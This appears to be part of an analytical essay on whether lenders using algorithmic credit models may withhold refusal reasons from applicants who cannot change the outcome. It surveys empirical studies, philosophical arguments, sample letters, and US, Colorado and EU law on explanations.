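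*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports another experiment, which suggests that explanations can even make unfairness harder to detect. People judged an unfair model after seeing different amounts of information about it. The two groups with the most information were the most likely to rate the model as fair and the least likely to identify its unfairness. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people noticed problems with race or gender in the predictions, a higher rate than in the other two groups. Only three participants across the study showed even a partial understanding of what the model mainly relied on. Since more information went with worse judgments, the study is a better argument against long explanations than against short lists.

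*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) reports a more encouraging result, but only for some people. Among participants with higher education, 78% complained when the decisions were sexist and 47% when they were not. Among those with less education, 36% and 32% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study compared sexist decisions with non-sexist ones, so it doesn't show how many people would have complained without an explanation. But it suggests that letters would protect some groups much better than others. Similarly, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, conclude that explanations can reveal bias only if somebody provides them and the recipients have the resources to use them.

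A letter that gives "age" as a reason is easier to interpret than most explanations, so these studies may understate what the older applicant would learn from hers. Audits also have weaknesses. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) says that existing audits often fail to reveal why unfairness arises, particularly when its source is structural.

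An audit's findings are also statistical, which can be a problem in court. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) says that the law needs a concrete decision that discrimination affected, so that somebody can name a defendant. It cites a ruling that required proof of discrimination in the particular case. An audit could therefore show that a lender treats older people worse and still leave each of them unaware that she might have a claim.

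On the whole, the evidence favours audits for discovering discrimination. But an audit doesn't correct the 62-year-old's false idea of why the lender refused her; someone would have to tell her the real reason.

### Immutable features can still be wrong

A person cannot undo a past bankruptcy, but somebody can delete a database record of one that never happened.

Suppose an applicant is 40 points short. As before, she can gain at most 15 points from clearing her card balances and 12 from a raise, so her prediction is fixed and the lender gives her no reasons. But her file contains a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with the same name, and it cost her 50 points. Without it she would have 110 points and get the loan. She needed to know about the bankruptcy entry, but the lender didn't tell her because it classed bankruptcies as something she couldn't change.

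Recourse verification can't detect this mistake because it relies on the applicant's file being accurate. People with recourse can have the same problem. In the HELOC experiments, the five features that record whether and how badly someone has been late with a payment were all set as immutable. A lender that followed those rules could never name any of the five in a letter, even if the record was false.

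The lender could address this problem by counting corrections among the changes open to an applicant, but it doesn't know which entries are wrong. If it assumes that any entry could be wrong, then anyone could reach an approved file through corrections, so everyone has recourse and the lender must give everyone reasons. If it assumes that every entry is right, the problem remains.

People can check their credit reports for errors whatever the denial letter says, but the report doesn't show which entries led to the denial. Without knowing this, people are less likely to pursue a small discrepancy. If the letter gives reasons, they can focus on a few entries out of hundreds. The lender may also have used facts that don't come from the credit report, such as income or time in the current job.

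The difference between changing a fact and correcting a record also matters outside lending. In November 2025 the *Guardian* reported on a trial in which HMRC, the UK tax authority, used Home Office travel data to flag families as emigrants and suspected them of child benefit fraud. In 46% of cases, the family was still living in the UK. Nobody can change where they travelled last year, so travel history would count as immutable. But a family can prove that it still lives in the UK if it knows that HMRC has flagged it as having emigrated.

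Knowing the reason for a decision is often not enough to challenge it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) draws on 168 legal cases to argue that people also need access to evidence. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can't verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Stewart finds that most accountability measures address only opacity and not four other causes of failed challenges. This is a good argument for giving applicants more than a list of reasons, but not for giving them less, because an applicant can't ask for the evidence behind an entry she has never heard of.

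### Whether people are owed reasons

Some philosophers think that withholding reasons wrongs the applicant even if she couldn't act on them. In *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), an interview published by Stanford University's AI institute, the political philosopher argues that organisations owe people explanations when AI makes decisions that affect their lives. Without reasons, people have no basis for objecting.

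Vredenburgh grounds this right in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People have an interest in being able to present their case to those who make decisions about them and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. Recourse serves the second interest. An applicant with a fixed prediction can't adapt her behaviour in any way that would help, so she can only present her case, and she can't do that properly if the lender gives her no reasons.

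Barocas and colleagues distinguish the aim of justifying a refusal, which rests on a moral view of autonomy, from the aim of guiding the applicant, which rests on an instrumental view. The recourse-only rule fits the instrumental view much better.

Critics of the moral view include Karlan and Kugelberg, who argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. Their argument covers explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions, which is the kind a refused applicant would claim. According to a summary by the research group MINT (2025), they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but think a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

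If Karlan and Kugelberg are right, a lender does not wrong an applicant merely by leaving her uninformed, and the case for giving her reasons depends on all the ways they would be useful. The older applicant who learns about the age limit can stop saving for this loan, look for a lender without such a limit, or complain. None of these requires recourse from the lender that refused her, so someone who takes this instrumental view could reject the recourse-only rule too.

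The moral view doesn't require lenders to send everyone the usual list either. Vredenburgh's right applies only where the burden of honouring it is tolerable, so a serious risk of misleading people could weigh against it. Sending an applicant four reasons that the lender expects her to mistake for advice also shows her little respect. But the lender could prevent the misunderstanding by adding a sentence to the letter at almost no cost, and respect for the applicant seems to require that more than it requires telling her nothing.

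### The autonomy paradox and the lender's power

A lender that cuts hundreds of features down to four has to judge which ones the applicant could use. Barocas and colleagues call the resulting problem the autonomy paradox. The lender gives reasons so that the applicant can decide for herself what to do, but to choose those reasons it has to judge on her behalf what would be valuable to her. It could choose better if it knew about her health, her family and her plans to study, but collecting this information, perhaps from social media, would invade her privacy, which is itself part of autonomy.

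They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting it came from. If lenders based credit decisions on friendships, people would have a reason to change their friends or hide them.

Giving up information and control is not always a loss. Few would say that people become less autonomous when they tell their lawyers private things and leave important decisions to them. But lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders have no such duty to applicants. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender choosing which interest rate its advice should aim at. The lender could let the applicant choose, pick the rate it thinks is right for her, or pick the one that earns it the most.

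Under the recourse-only rule, the lender would also decide whether she gets any reasons. If its limits on how much her situation could change are too tight, it may class her prediction as fixed even though her sister would act as guarantor or her employer has just promised her a raise. She can't point out the mistake if she doesn't know the lender made that judgment. The lender has little incentive to look for such mistakes, since a refusal without reasons is harder to challenge.

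Supporters of the proposal can answer that lenders already have a lot of power over what goes into a letter, and that responsiveness scores would reduce it. A lender that uses SHAP chooses the reference group and the reason codes, usually in private. Actionability constraints are at least explicit, so other people can read and dispute them. This is a good reason to compute the scores and publish the constraints. But it is also a reason to show the applicant the result, because she knows best what she can change.

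Barocas and colleagues suggest two legal remedies. At a minimum, lenders should disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's, to make explanations serve the applicant's best interests. Such a duty would be hard to reconcile with telling an applicant nothing when she can't change the prediction, because the most useful advice for her may be to try another lender.

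### What applicants can infer from silence

In the lending experiments, people with joint recourse got no list of reasons, and neither did people with no recourse. An applicant who knows that the lender explains refusals only to people with recourse might take a missing list to mean that nothing could help her. She would be right only 38% of the time with logistic regression on heloc, and about 3% of the time with the random forest on givemecredit.

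The lender could make silence a more accurate sign of a fixed prediction by warning people with joint recourse and withholding reasons only from people whose predictions are fixed. Anyone who got no reasons and knew the rule would then learn the discouraging part of the explanation, that no change would help her, but not the cause.

Applicants who don't know about the rule can't infer even this much. They may think the lender forgot to include the reasons, or suspect that it is hiding something, and keep trying to qualify.

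By comparing their letters, a group of people could learn more than any one of them could alone. In the age-and-savings example, the model refuses 120 people. The 50 who are under 60 would all get a letter that names savings, and the 70 who are 60 or over would all get a letter without reasons. An advocacy organisation that collected enough letters could work out from this pattern that the lender had an age limit, which none of the 70 could work out from her own letter.

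A lender that wanted to reveal nothing would have to send the same uninformative letter to everyone it refused. But then people with recourse would lose the guidance the proposal was designed to give them.

### Plain notices and separate lists

The simplest alternative to silence is for the lender to tell a person with a fixed prediction something like "No change open to you would have altered this decision." Under the recourse-only rule, she has to guess this. The notice can be fully reliable, provided that the lender's constraints exclude only what is impossible for everyone and the lender has checked every version of her file that she could reach. If the lender has only sampled possible changes, it should say that it found none that would help.

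The lender should state in the notice that it applies only to the lender's current model, and only if the facts in the file are correct. Without the second qualification, the notice might discourage the applicant whose file wrongly lists a bankruptcy from looking for the error.

Even a true notice may give too little information. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, considers someone who asks why an organisation made a decision and is told that an opaque algorithm made it. This is an answer of a sort, but for most purposes it is clearly inadequate as an explanation. The plain notice has a similar weakness, since the applicant learns that she can stop trying but not why the lender refused her.

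The lender could therefore send two lists, one headed "what counted against you" and the other "what would help". The lists would often be very different, as the comparison by Blattner and colleagues suggests. For the older applicant in the age-and-savings example, the first list would contain her age and her savings, and the second would contain only the word "nothing". Seeing both might stop her from treating the first as advice, though nobody seems to have tested this. An "even if" statement is another way to separate what counted from what would help.

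The options compare as follows for a person with a fixed prediction:

| What the lender sends | Discourages useless changes | Can reveal an error in the file | Can reveal that age counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | Only if she knows the rule | No | No |
| The usual list | No | Yes, if the wrong entry is on it | Yes, if age is on it |
| A plain notice | Yes | No | No |
| Two separate lists | Yes | Yes, if the wrong entry is on the first | Yes, if age is on the first |

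Including two lists would make the letter longer, and the first list would have the problems of whatever method the lender used to produce it. If the lender used SHAP, for example, the choice of background data could determine whether age appeared on the list at all. The lender could also leave out the reasons that embarrassed it most.

### A true explanation for everyone

A lender may have something useful to put in the letter even when no part of a person's file would be certain to change the decision if it were different. Amgoud and Cooper call such a part a necessary reason, and they prove that some people have none. They also describe sufficient reasons, which list new values that would have produced a different decision, and one version of these exists for everyone.

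If the model approves at least one possible file, the lender can list every point on which that file differs from the applicant's. If she had the approved file's values on all those points, the two files would be identical, so the model would approve her too. The lender can then remove any differences that aren't needed for approval. For the older applicant, the two that remain are being under 60 and having savings of at least 60K.

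This version requires the rest of the applicant's file to stay the same. A stronger version would guarantee approval whatever the rest of the file contained, but Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always provide such a guarantee using only new values. Suppose a model approves only people who have exactly one loan and a guarantor. An applicant with one loan and no guarantor could qualify by finding a guarantor, but the lender should tell her that this works only if she still has exactly one loan.

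According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing tools for counterfactual explanations produce the weaker kind. Their theory doesn't distinguish features people can change from those they can't. This is useful here because it lets the lender explain a refusal to someone who has no way to reverse it, though it would be a serious fault in a method for giving advice. The lender must then add that the applicant can't make the changes the explanation describes.

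A lender can also always say something true about why it refused her. The whole of her file guarantees the refusal under the current model, so there must be some smallest part of it that does so by itself. For the older applicant, her age is one such part and her lack of savings is another. Her letter could read:

> We refused your application because you are over 60. Your savings are also below 60K, which alone would have been enough for us to refuse. We would have approved the same application from someone under 60 with savings of at least 60K. Saving more will not get you this loan from us. If we have your age or savings wrong, please tell us.

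The lender may not want to send this letter, since it states the age limit outright. But every sentence in it is true, she can check both facts, and it is unlikely to make her start saving.

This would be harder in practice than in the two-feature example. A true explanation is mathematically guaranteed to exist, but with hundreds of features, the smallest set that guarantees a refusal might be long and hard to compute. There may also be many such sets, so a lender could avoid the most revealing one, for example by picking a set that mentions card balances over one that mentions age.

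### Joint changes and repairs to the model

A sufficient reason can also serve as advice for someone with joint recourse. The applicant who is 26 points short could learn from a letter that she would qualify if she cleared all her card balances, which would add 15 points, and got a raise that added at least 11 more. Such a letter could help many of the people who received no list in the lending experiments.

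Ideally, the lender would offer several combinations, since it doesn't know which would be easiest for her. But Barocas and colleagues warn that if a lender gives out many combinations, or lets people experiment freely with changes to their files, outsiders may learn enough to reconstruct the model. Firms that worry about their intellectual property, or about people gaming the model, are unlikely to allow that. A single combination in each letter would reveal much less.

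Someone with a fixed prediction needs a different model to get the loan, however well the lender writes its letter. The lender may be able to switch to one that is equally accurate and leaves fewer people without recourse, as the heloc results suggest. If the problem is discrimination, the lender can use established techniques to reduce it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* mentions adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model can't guess people's protected characteristics from its outputs, and post-processing, which adjusts the outputs afterwards. Neither guarantees recourse for any particular person, because a lender can treat two groups equally on average and still leave some members of both with fixed predictions.

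Repairs to the model also take time, and applicants the lender has already refused won't know about them. If the lender told these applicants that no change would help, it should rerun the repaired model on their files and invite those who would now qualify, or who now have recourse, to apply again.

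## Would the law let a lender withhold the reasons?

US law doesn't let a lender choose freely between silence, a plain notice and two separate lists. Cheon and colleagues write that lenders can readily replace SHAP and LIME, the methods they now use to comply with the rules on explanations, with responsiveness scores. That claim is wrong under US credit law, and probably under European law, when applied to the recourse-only rule. A lender could still add the scores to a letter that gives the reasons for the refusal.

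### The rules for a US refusal letter

Regulation B sets out the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Reserve wrote it in the 1970s, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the reasons it gives for denying credit must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal policies.

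The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how lenders that use scoring systems should apply this:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with creditworthiness. The CFPB's example is the age of her car.
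- It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.
- If a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor.

None of these rules depends on whether the applicant can change anything. The CFPB's examples of automatic refusal include a past bankruptcy, which she can't undo, and being a minor, which will change only as she gets older. A lender must therefore disclose a principal reason even if she can't use it to seek recourse. It doesn't have to tell her which direction a factor would need to change, though an applicant seeking recourse badly needs to know that.

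### Silence for people with fixed predictions

A lender that refused to give reasons to people with fixed predictions would breach the regulation. A lender that sent them only a notice that no change would have helped would also breach it, because the notice doesn't name any factor that the lender scored. The lender could add the notice to a letter that gives reasons.

The regulation does allow a lender to delay, because its letter can tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for the reasons instead of stating them. A lender could therefore send reasons at once to people with recourse and send everyone else only this notice. That seems to be as close as a US lender can lawfully come to the recourse-only rule, and the lender would still have to give the reasons to anyone who asked.

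Even this might invite a discrimination complaint. In the age-and-savings example, refused applicants under 60 would get reasons immediately, while those 60 or over would have to ask. The Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, which presumably includes the letter.

In a proposal to amend Regulation B, the Federal Reserve (1999) wrote that notices enable "some recipients to identify and remedy credit problems" and may also help to detect discrimination. It discussed an exception for changes that a creditor makes to all or nearly all accounts of one type, where a notice seemed unnecessary. This exception depends on whether the creditor has singled the customer out, not on whether she could do anything about the decision.

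The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) restates a similar rule for special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to a particular group. One of its examples is an energy conservation program for the elderly. A 40-year-old can't make herself eligible for that program, but a lender that rejects her application must still notify her under section 1002.9.

### Would a list of responsive features be enough?

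The CFPB's two sample methods pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average for either applicants who narrowly passed or all applicants. A lender may use any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to either. The interpretation doesn't define that phrase, but the phrase refers to results, so we can compare the lists of factors that different methods produce.

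Suppose an applicant has 90 points at the lender that approves at 100. As before, she can gain up to 15 points by clearing her card balances and up to 12 from a raise.

| Factor | Her points compared with people who just passed | Most she can gain | Place on the CFPB method's list | Place on the responsiveness list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent bankruptcy | −30 | 0 | 1 | Not listed |
| Length of credit history | −14 | 0 | 2 | Not listed |
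| Card balances | −8 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Income | −4 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Everything else | +46 | 0 | Not listed | Not listed |

The responsiveness list gives her two useful suggestions but omits the two factors that lowered her score the most. The bankruptcy is clearly a principal reason, so a letter containing only this list would break the rule against omitting one. If she were 40 points short, the responsiveness list would be empty, but the CFPB's method would still produce reasons.

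The two kinds of list sometimes agree. The younger applicant in the age-and-savings example would get savings as her only reason either way. But a method has to work for everyone the lender refuses, and with logistic regression on heloc, 59% of refused applicants would get no responsiveness list. A regulator probably couldn't call those results substantially similar.

SHAP is in a much stronger legal position. In a points system, the total score f is the sum of separate points f_i for each factor, and the formula for the Shapley value reduces to

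$$\phi_i(x)=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[f_i(Z_i)\bigr]$$

A factor's SHAP value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the background average, which is what the CFPB's methods calculate. SHAP reproduces the first method if the background is people who barely passed, and the second if it is all applicants. This holds only if the lender applies SHAP to the points total, not to the final decision to approve or refuse.

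The match is less exact in practice. Many lenders use all approved applicants as the background, which is neither of the CFPB's groups. A boosted model also has no separate points for each factor, and the CFPB doesn't explain how to apply its methods to such a model. SHAP is a natural extension of those methods, but its results might not always be similar enough to theirs. A lender that replaced SHAP with responsiveness scores would still move further from the CFPB's methods.

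The responsiveness list in the table omits a principal reason, the bankruptcy, even on the reading most favorable to the lender. The lender could argue that a factor is a principal reason only if changing it would have altered the decision. This has some appeal, because it would keep savings out of the older applicant's letter. But the applicant would have passed easily without the bankruptcy, so it still counts. The list omits it only because she can't change it, and the rule on automatic refusals shows that the CFPB doesn't accept that excuse.

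### Adding a second list

The interpretation does not forbid a lender from adding a list of responsive features to the principal reasons. The letter would need to label the two clearly. Otherwise the applicant in the table might think her card balances were the main reason for the refusal, and the letter would no longer describe the decision accurately.

Many refusal letters already contain two lists, one of the reasons for the refusal and one of the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. If a lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four of these factors, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. The CFPB warns that they don't replace the reasons for the refusal. The responsive features could therefore add a third list, and an applicant might have to sort through a dozen items.

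The regulation already offers a better option for an applicant who could get a smaller loan. The lender can send a counteroffer and the refusal notice in a single letter, for which the regulation supplies a sample form. The letter tells the applicant both why the lender refused her original request and how much it would lend her.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*, including two circulars about refusal letters. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB had told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it had warned them not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if that reason wasn't accurate.

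The circulars only explained existing duties. Their withdrawal may mean that the CFPB will enforce these duties less actively, but lenders still have them.

In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule that made larger changes to Regulation B. It took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The rule doesn't amend section 1002.9, and the CFPB states that it doesn't add or revise any disclosure requirements.

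It does weaken one argument for withholding reasons. Cheon and colleagues suggest that audits can replace the letter as a way to expose discrimination. Under the old rule, an audit could support a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harmed a protected group without a legitimate business justification. The CFPB now says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow such claims. On that reading, an audit showing that a lender's use of ZIP codes shut out a disproportionate number of Black applicants would not be enough to support a claim under the Act unless the lender had intentionally used ZIP codes as a proxy for race. Disparate impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not most other loans.

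In the United States, a scoring system may use age to predict repayment, but it may not count an elderly applicant's age against her. The model in the age-and-savings example would therefore be unlawful for elderly applicants. A letter that named age would give such an applicant evidence of the violation, but under the recourse-only rule she would never receive it.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the April rule in court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Another challenge is pending in the District of Columbia. The rule didn't change the duty to give reasons, so striking it down wouldn't affect that duty.

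### Colorado's new law

State law can reach decisions that the federal credit rules don't cover. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI Act. It applies to software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

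Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the software played. It must also explain how to request more information, such as the types and sources of personal data used. The person can ask how to correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but the organisation only has to offer this review as far as is "commercially reasonable".

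These duties don't depend on recourse either, but they leave more room for the recourse-only rule than federal credit law does. The statute doesn't expressly require a list of the features that counted most. The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the software's output, but the applicant has no right to see them. A Colorado employer could perhaps give such lists only to rejected applicants who had recourse, as long as everyone received the required description and information about their rights. The attorney general's rules may prevent this.

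A Colorado lender couldn't do the same, because the federal rules still apply to it. The new law lets a lender use its federal notice to meet the state requirements, but only if that notice also contains what the state requires. The law firm Cooley calls this a "limited disclosure safe harbor" in *The New Colorado AI Act*. A lender that withheld the reasons would have no valid federal notice to rely on.

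### What a credit score explanation must contain in the European Union

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

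The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what this phrase meant. The Austrian court's expert thought the customer in the case should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year.

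In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the credit agency used and how. The agency can't avoid this duty because its system is complicated.

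The judges also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judges didn't limit it to changes that the person could make. A lender could therefore give this kind of explanation to people with fixed predictions too, as in the sample letter to the older applicant.

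A bare list of responsive features would probably not satisfy the law, because it gives no amounts and may leave out other data the lender used, such as the applicant's age. The lender could instead report some of the results from calculating the scores.

The right to an explanation also does not depend on recourse. According to the CJEU, its main purpose in these cases is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. Someone with a fixed prediction may want to do that too.

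The judgment also leaves companies little room to decide for themselves what to withhold. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

The GDPR lets EU or national legislators restrict the right in order to protect the person who holds it. This is the most plausible legal basis for a recourse-only rule in Europe, but it would require legislation, so a lender could not rely on its own policy. The restriction would also have to respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate, which would be hard to show if a warning beside the reasons could prevent the same wasted effort.

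The right to this explanation has two practical limits. The applicant has to ask for it, whereas a US lender must contact her first. And the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, though the CJEU reads this broadly. According to Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

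### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with the help of a high-risk system. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Under Article 86, a person can request an explanation if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

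Article 86 contains no exception for people without recourse, so a lender could not refuse a valid request on the grounds that the applicant had no way to change the prediction. Listing only responsive features would also be risky, because the list could omit a main element of the decision. If a past bankruptcy decided the case, it would surely be a main element, even if the applicant could do nothing about it.

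It is less clear when people can start using this right. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions a May 2026 political agreement among EU bodies to delay implementing the Act. The delay was aimed mainly at the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter but applies only to high-risk systems, so it is uncertain whether its start date has effectively moved too. In the meantime, an applicant can still use the GDPR if the loan officer who refused her relied heavily on an automated score.
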